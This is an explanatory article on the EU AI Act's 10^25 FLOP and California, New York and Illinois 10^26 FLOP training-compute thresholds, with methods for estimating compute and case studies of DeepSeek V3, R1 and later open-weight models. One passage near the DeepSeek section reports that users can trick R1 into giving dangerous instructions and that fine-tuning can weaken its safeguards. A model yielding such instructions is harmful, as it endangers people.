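# Highly capable AI models trained below the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP legal thresholds

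## What the thresholds say and how training compute is counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, such as the language models behind chatbots, poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Developers of models above a threshold have extra testing, reporting and publication duties. Some models trained below one or both thresholds perform nearly as well as models above them, so it matters exactly where the thresholds are and how to tell which side a model falls on.

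### Why lawmakers count operations

Compute is easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual three reasons: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. A company can also estimate a large run's total compute before training ends, because it has to set aside chips and money months ahead, whereas capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data into one number.

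With a given method, a developer who uses more compute to train a larger model on more data generally gets a more capable model. But algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, keeps improving and differs between developers. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but keeps it as the criterion it considers most suitable at present.

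Another weakness is that regulators rely on developers to report their own compute figures. Ansari examined the EU Act, British practice and the 2023 US federal order, which tied reporting duties to compute until it was revoked in January 2025. None of the three had an independent technical means of checking those figures.

### The EU line

The AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. The lower tier starts at about 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission treats this much training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers in this tier must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation duties.

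The next tier up is models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their providers must also run evaluations that include adversarial testing, assess and reduce risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its hardware. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models, so a company that gives its models away has considerably more obligations at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than at 9 × 10^24.

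Article 51 puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities, which the provider can rebut. The European Commission reads "most advanced" as a moving standard, so a model could meet it one year and fall short the next.

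A provider whose model has passed 10^25 FLOP, or foreseeably will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. Notification can be due before training begins, because under the guidelines providers should estimate training compute before the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from a mass of data. In the notice, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it was calculated. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 must monitor the total during training and afterwards.

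The provider may submit arguments with its notice that its model is an exception. It carries the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Actual or forecast benchmark results are the natural evidence. Safety measures don't count, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risks that the safeguards address. The duties apply while the Commission deliberates and end only if it tells the provider that it accepts the arguments.

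The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it finds that the model matches the most advanced ones in capabilities or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and it must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Better Regulation's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the list, which begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute, which the estimated cost of training can help indicate. The provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision. It can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give new reasons.

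It is unclear whether the Commission had used this power by early December 2026, as no official decision naming a model has come to light. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported, citing an internal document, that the Commission had given the criteria for designation lower priority in its plans for the year.

On the Commission's reading, a model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the systemic-risk class whatever its compute, but the duty to notify arises only from the compute figure or from a large modification of a model already in the class. A developer with a very capable model at 5 × 10^24 FLOP therefore need not send a notification, and unless officials act on their own, there may never be a ruling on whether the model belongs in the class. The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not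 enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies the term "frontier model" to any foundation model whose training took over 10^26 operations, whether on whole numbers or on numbers with a fractional part. It defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. The statute counts the operations used in the first training run and in any later substantive changes, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training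 strengthens whatever earned a high score.

Extending SB 53 to a strong model trained below the compute threshold would require legislation. An earlier draft would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definitions, but under the final text, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the Legislature must adopt.

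Anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These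 developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, point out that most of the law's requirements therefore apply only to developers that cross both the compute and revenue thresholds.

A large developer's framework applies only to its frontier models, and a transparency report is required only when the developer releases one. A company with billions in revenue and one model above 10^26 FLOP can therefore release a second model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP without meeting either requirement. If something goes wrong with the second model, the developer is "encouraged, but not required" by the statute to report it. The California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may in future pose significant catastrophic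 risk, and that more legislation may then be needed.

New York and Illinois now use California's definitions almost word for word. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, it covered models above 10^26 operations that had also cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered certain models derived from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. An amendment in March 2026 removed the cost test and the distillation clause, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's wording instead. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million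 for repeat violations, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. Illinois followed in July 2026 with an act whose threshold definitions are "materially identical" to those of the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The act has the same 72-hour deadline as New York's, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, but goes further than either state's law by requiring independent audits. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, set a date one year later for frameworks and audits.

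The removal of New York's distillation clause is the change that matters most for small models. The original act would have treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, even if it used far fewer than 10^26 operations, as long as its compute cost more than $5 million. None of the three states has such a rule now, so their laws cover few models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number above 10^26 operations at "only a handful", with analysts projecting about 30 by 2027.

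### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers can add up their own totals. Everyone else has to work from whatever the developer has published, and there are two direct ways to do it. (Where a developer publishes too little for either, researchers sometimes guess the compute from a model's test scores, which is a good deal less reliable.)

The first way starts from the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so 2 operations. Then comes the backward pass, in which the training software works out how to change each parameter, and this costs about twice as much, another 4. That makes 6 operations per parameter per token:

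training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a little over a third of the state threshold of 10^26. EU law therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, but California law doesn't class it as a frontier model. An error of 30% in either direction would put the figure between 2.7 and 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, still between the two thresholds.

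The European Commission's version of the formula uses the total number of parameters, but it applies only to "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token, as Llama 3.1 does. Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so only the active parameters should be counted. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Using the total by mistake would give 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the state threshold. The guidelines' more general rule, which does cover these designs, is to multiply the number of passes by the operations each pass actually takes. The short formula also omits the computation that relates tokens to one another, which is negligible for most large models but grows with the length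 of the text.

The second way starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is its theoretical maximum, and utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, after time spent waiting for data and other chips. One of the European Commission's worked examples is an unnamed language model whose developer reported 370,000 hours of work on Nvidia H100 chips, which each have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

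By the same arithmetic, reaching 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation takes about 5.6 million H100-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks. Reaching the 10^26 FLOP threshold in state law takes ten times as many chip-hours, which is almost eight months on 10,000 chips or a little over three weeks on 100,000.

Utilisation is the least certain input. The Commission's example assumes 50%, and at 35% the same chip-hours would give 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, 30% less. Peak speed can also mislead, because chips run faster with less precise numbers and an outsider may not know which format the developer used. Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally whatever its precision, so switching to lower-precision arithmetic doesn't reduce the legal total. If the developer has published both a token count and chip-hours, an analyst can do both calculations and compare the results.

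### What goes into the count

Either formula gives the compute for one stretch of training, but a model's legal total may have to cover several stretches, along with work that is not training in the narrow sense. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, and its recitals name pre-training, synthetic data generation (using a model to write training material) and fine-tuning. From this, the European Commission derives a general rule that providers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. The state statutes address what to count in one sentence.

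| Operations spent on | EU guidelines | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data, even samples later discarded | Included | No mention |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Left out | No mention |
| Training the "parent" model in distillation | Left out | No mention |
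| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | Left out | No mention |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Left out | No mention |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Left out | No mention |

The guidelines count all the compute used to generate synthetic data, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the operations for all 100 count. In distillation, however, they don't count the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train and generates a trillion tokens of private training data for a small model. Generating the tokens takes only forward passes, at 2 operations per parameter per token, so the small model's total rises by 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the EU threshold.

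Under the guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run counts as work on the same model. Compute from later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning therefore adds to the existing total, even if the provider sells the result under a new name.

Providers may estimate training compute by any method, so long as in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%, and they are expected to document their assumptions. This margin is harmless for most models, but a provider whose model is close to the 10^25 threshold can report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, and so never notify.

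The European Commission has a separate rule for modified models, which is important for open-weight models because anyone can download their trained parameters. Whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the original figure uses a third of 10^25 FLOP as the threshold if the original is in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. For Llama 3.1 405B the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for new models, to modify it without taking on a provider's duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold, but it is lower for models trained with less compute. A company that adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24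 exceeds it, and the new version's total is above 10^25 because the original training compute also counts.

The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they do not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still give providers in Europe some guidance, whereas the American statutes leave basic questions open. The statutes do not specify whether generating synthetic data is part of "the original training run", or whether the compute for reinforcement learning includes the model's many attempts at each task or only the updates that follow. Whether the attempts count can make a large difference for models that learn to reason at length. The statutes also do not specify a margin of error or a method of estimation.

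They have no one-third rule either. The text counts the original run plus any modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but it does not specify whether that preceding model has to be the developer's own. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them, and warns that later training could take a model over 10^26 FLOP even if its pre-training stayed below. New York may settle these questions first, because its Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, while California's law gives its agency no similar power.

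## DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released an open-weight language model called V3 in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model built on V3 that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. V3 competed with the best American chatbots at the time, and R1 came close to o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. DeepSeek had trained both with about a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. People were already asking whether the thresholds were in the right place before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply and before California passed SB 53.

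### V3's training compute

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token passes through only 37 billion of them. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula based on active parameters gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the state threshold. Adding a generous 30% for what the short formula leaves out and for a later stage that trained V3 to handle longer documents would bring the total to 4.3 × 10^24, still less than half the EU threshold.

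DeepSeek also published its chip-hours, which allow a check from the hardware side. It reported 2.79 million hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. That is 2,048 chips running for 57 days, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek's latest open source language model competes with GPT-4.5* (2025). Dividing the operations by the chip-seconds gives the average speed of each chip:

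(3.3 × 10^24) ÷ (2.79 × 10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second

An H800's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in the usual 16-bit arithmetic, so this is a utilisation of 33%. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the peak is twice as high and the utilisation about 17%. Both figures are within the 15% to 35% range that the research group Epoch AI assumes for pre-training in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, so the speed is plausible.

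Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, its model from July 2024. That is 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and the operation count is also between 11 and 12 times as high. The average speed per chip is therefore almost the same, at 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second. Meta trained in 16-bit arithmetic, which should have made its chips slower than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's chips probably lost this advantage while waiting for data from one another. V3's design requires them to exchange a lot of data, and the H800's slow connections make the waits longer.

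The reported chip-hours also limit how much compute V3's training could have used. If every H800 had run at full 16-bit speed for all 2.79 million hours, the total would have been 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Exceeding the threshold with 8-bit arithmetic would have required utilisation above 50%, well outside Epoch AI's range. V3 could therefore be over the threshold only if DeepSeek had understated both its chip-hours and the size of the model or its training data. No regulator has audited these figures, but anyone can count the parameters in the published files.

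### How the design saves compute and money

Four features of V3 received most of the credit for its low cost. Only the first, its mixture-of-experts design, directly reduces the number of operations that count toward the legal thresholds.

In most of V3's layers there are 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and picks eight. One further expert processes every token. The model can therefore store what it has learned in 671 billion parameters while computing with 37 billion at a time. A dense model with 671 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would have taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is six times the EU threshold. (Popular accounts describe one expert for maths, another for coding and so on, but nobody assigns the subjects. The router and the experts learn together.)

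A router tends to send most of the tokens to some of the experts, so the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, which can make the model slightly worse at its main task. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus in the router's scoring, and its training software raised the bonus for underused experts and lowered it for overused ones.

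The second feature, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. To generate each token, a model uses numbers computed from every earlier token, which it stores to avoid recomputing them. For a model of V3's shape, the standard method stores about 33,000 numbers per token per layer. V3 compresses these into 576 and reconstructs what it needs. This hardly changes the FLOP count for pre-training, but it greatly reduces the memory needed to produce long answers, which mattered for R1.

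Third, 8-bit arithmetic halves the memory each number takes and doubles the chip's peak speed compared with 16-bit arithmetic, without changing the number of operations counted toward the legal thresholds. But eight bits can distinguish only 256 values, and one unusually large number in a block can make the rest round to nearly zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled small groups of numbers separately and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In its test runs, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

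The fourth feature is multi-token prediction, which trains V3 to predict the next two tokens at each position instead of only one. This takes a little more compute, but the model learns more from the same text. After training, the module that makes the extra prediction can speed up text generation by drafting a second token for the main model to check. DeepSeek found that these drafts were right 85% to 90% of the time.

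Little of V3's design was new. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixture-of-experts designs through Google's GShard in 2020 and the Mixtral model in January 2024, and concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden development. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 17 innovations in V3's pre-training and found that DeepSeek had developed five of them. That count may be too high, since developers tend to cite their own work.

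How far ahead of its time V3 was depends on the baseline. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. That would account for a 1.6-fold reduction over the five months between Llama 3.1 405B and V3. The actual reduction was 11-fold, and V3 was mostly the better model. But Llama was easy to beat on efficiency because Meta had chosen a dense design. Dario Amodei, the head of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, compared V3 with the leading closed models instead. Bruegel's *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025) reports his argument that DeepSeek cut training costs eightfold but its performance was a factor of two behind, for a net gain of about four, which is roughly on the trend. Amodei had an interest in playing V3 down, and closed developers don't publish the figures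 needed to check his comparison. If he is right, though, lawmakers defending a fixed threshold can't treat V3 as an exception, because a model that was on trend would have successors needing even less compute.

### V3's scores in December 2024

DeepSeek compared V3 with the leading models that, like V3, answered without a long reasoning stage. The scores are percentages, except for Codeforces, where they show the share of human competitors the model outperformed.

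| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 90.2 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 39.2 | 23.3 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 51.6 | 25.3 | 23.6 | 20.3 |
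| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 |

V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o on all six tests. It easily beat Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics and contest programming, but lost to it on general knowledge and science, and trailed it by almost nine points on the test closest to a software engineer's job. V3 also scored only 24.9% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o.

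The outside firm Artificial Analysis measured slightly lower scores, 85% on MATH-500 and 56% on GPQA, according to The Decoder. On the firm's overall index, V3 tied for sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, behind OpenAI's and Google's newest models. V3 was therefore near the frontier in December 2024 but not at it, and it owed much of its standing to mathematics and code. Still, it beat Llama on every benchmark in the table. Llama is the only rival there with published compute figures, and the EU presumes that it poses systemic risk.

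Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* describes V3 as extremely good compared with its peers for a given amount of compute. The researcher Andrej Karpathy called the budget "a joke" for a model of this quality, which he would have expected to need at least 16,000 chips. He added that developers would still need large clusters to build frontier models.

In March 2025 DeepSeek released an update, V3-0324, which often outscored OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics and knowledge tests. DeepSeek kept the same pre-trained base and changed only the later training.

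### How DeepSeek made R1 from V3

R1 starts from V3-Base, which is V3 after pre-training but before DeepSeek turned it into a chatbot. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek gave it problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a computer can check, either by comparing the result with a reference answer or by running the code against tests.

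For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. Leaving aside a separate reward for correct layout, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and the training algorithm then worked out how much better or worse each answer was than the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. The algorithm usually used before this one needed a second model, often as large as the first, to predict the rewards. Comparing answers within a group makes that model unnecessary, which saves memory and compute.

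When all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the method has no signal to learn from. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on a base model that already gets some of the problems right. Epoch AI makes this point in its account of R1's training, and adds that much of the public discussion had confused pre-training with reinforcement learning. R1's low-cost reinforcement learning worked because V3's much more expensive pre-training had already produced a capable base model.

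Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer as it more often rechecked its work and tried other approaches. They were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To produce R1, the DeepSeek team went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, then ran more reinforcement learning. They had the resulting model write many solutions and kept about 600,000 with correct answers. They then added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

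All this made R1 far more pleasant to use. On AlpacaEval, where another AI model judges the quality of general answers, R1 scored 87.6%, compared with 24.7% for R1-Zero. But it also weakened the model in science, where R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, below R1-Zero's 75.8%.

### What the second stage cost

Guo and colleagues report a total of 147,000 H800-hours: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning examples and 41,000 for R1. At $2 an hour, that is $294,000. The total is about 5% of the chip-hours V3 took.

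Chips do less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because most of the time goes to generating answers one token at a time. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5% to 20%, at which 147,000 hours come to between 3 × 10^22 and 1 × 10^23 FLOP. Added to V3's 3.3 × 10^24, the total is at most 3.4 × 10^24. Even if the chips had run at their full 16-bit speed throughout, the total would be 3.8 × 10^24, far below either threshold.

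Several legal uncertainties about counting compute do not matter for R1. DeepSeek's chip-hours include both the model's attempts at each task and the updates that follow, so it makes no difference which of them state laws count. The sum above also includes both V3 and R1, which the EU guidelines require counting as one model.

Under the EU's one-third rule on modified models, another company could have downloaded V3-Base, doubled its mathematics scores with the same training as R1, and released the result without taking on a provider's duties. The rule's limit for V3 is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the whole R1 programme used at most a tenth of that on Epoch AI's assumptions.

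### R1 against o1

The table compares R1 with the December 2024 version of o1, and includes V3 to show what the second stage added. Scores are percentages except for Codeforces, where this table uses ratings like those in chess.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (recent programming problems) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
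| Codeforces | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

The two models scored about the same in mathematics and contest programming. R1 trailed by four points in science, eight in code editing and 17 in factual recall. Reinforcement learning had mainly improved the skills that DeepSeek could check automatically and in bulk. Software engineering tests take a long time to run, so the team had done little reinforcement learning on them, and R1 improved little in that area. R1 also couldn't use tools such as search engines or calculators.

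These figures have two limitations. The DeepSeek team took o1's scores from OpenAI's publications because access to o1 from mainland China was difficult, so the two models weren't run under identical conditions. The team also removed test questions from the training data by searching for matching strings of words, which it acknowledges would miss paraphrases. But R1 also did well on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. On 24 January 2025, it tied for first place with o1 and an experimental Gemini model after the ranking was corrected for style.

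### The $5.6 million

The $5.6 million figure that most people remember about DeepSeek is the 2.79 million chip-hours for V3 multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. After R1's release in January, investors compared it with the billions that American companies were spending, and stocks then lost about a trillion dollars in value, according to Bruegel.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers V3 from the beginning of pre-training to the finished chatbot. There was confusion about this from the start, and Bruegel mistakenly wrote in March 2025 that DeepSeek's low-cost claim covered only the fine-tuning of R1. DeepSeek did not publish a cost for R1 until September 2025, when *Nature* printed the R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that this cost, $294,000, was in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model.

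The better objection is that nobody could have built V3 for $5.6 million. DeepSeek said at release that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries, and it counts two months' rent on a 2,048-chip cluster rather than the much higher price of buying one. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a minority of AI developers' spending on research and development compute. Becoming a company like DeepSeek therefore costs far more than $5.6 million.

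Most of these omissions don't matter for the legal thresholds. Salaries and hardware purchases aren't computing operations, the EU guidelines exclude research, and the state laws don't mention it. Counting research could have brought V3 up to the EU threshold. If DeepSeek's experiments had used twice as much compute as V3's final run, the total would have been almost exactly 10^25 FLOP.

Training data is a less clear-cut case. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 partly on answers from an earlier model in the R1 series. Under the EU guidelines, only the compute used to generate those answers counts, and it is small. V3 may also have learned from competitors' models. Guo and colleagues write that they added no synthetic data to V3-Base's pre-training, but that some of the web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3's total does not include the compute OpenAI used to produce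 those answers. Bruegel thinks DeepSeek probably used o1 to generate R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples, while the DeepSeek team says they came from V3 and an intermediate version of R1. Even if Bruegel is right, this would affect how much credit DeepSeek deserves but barely change the legal compute count.

### The European Commission's response

In spring 2025 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told the legal news service Out-Law that large numbers of models were probably already above 10^25 FLOP, but that "DeepSeek has shown that frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He said that the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks and other indicators of capability should supplement it. He added that the AI Office, the Commission department in charge of these rules, could designate models based on their capabilities.

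Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* said the Commission could respond by raising the threshold, which would suit its wish to cut red tape, or by lowering it, which would acknowledge what DeepSeek had done. Out-Law thought it highly likely that the Commission would at least consider designating a model as widely used as DeepSeek's, whatever its compute. A model's reach is among the criteria for designation, and by September 2025 people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

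The Commission kept the threshold at 10^25 FLOP in its July 2025 guidelines and is not known to have designated V3 or R1. R1 therefore remains in the lower tier, where its open-source licence exempts DeepSeek from the documentation duties. DeepSeek has until August 2027 to meet the remaining duties.

DeepSeek has no duty to test R1 for systemic risks, but it published its own safety tests and rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. Guo and colleagues warn that users can trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, such as how to make explosives, and that its better reasoning makes such plans more workable. Anyone who downloads the model can weaken its protections further by fine-tuning it.

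## Later open-weight models: Kimi, Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek V4

In the two years after V3, DeepSeek and several competitors, most of them also Chinese, released stronger open-weight models with similar mixture-of-experts designs. Until the summer of 2026, the main ones stayed below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although DeepSeek's V4 Pro was so close that a full count of its training compute might put it above. The strongest open-weight model at the end of 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is almost certainly above that threshold and probably below the state threshold of 10^26.

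### Training compute of the main models

The table estimates training compute as 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Where a model's token count is missing, it shows how many tokens the model would have needed to reach 10^25 FLOP.

| Model (developer) | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | EU line, 10^25 | State line, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
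| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 32 billion | About 30.5 trillion, including K2's | 5.9 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
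| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (Alibaba) | February 2026 | 17 billion | Undisclosed | 10^25 at 98 trillion tokens | Almost certainly below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Too close to call | Below |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | June and August 2026 | 40 billion, if unchanged | Unknown | 10^25 at 42 trillion tokens | Probably below | Below |
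| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 104 billion | Undisclosed | 10^25 at 16 trillion tokens | Almost certainly above | Almost certainly below |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | August 2026 | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | At most 4.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | October 2026 | 104 billion | K3's, plus more reinforcement learning | More than K3 | Almost certainly above | Probably below |
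| Ergo (Amazon) | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

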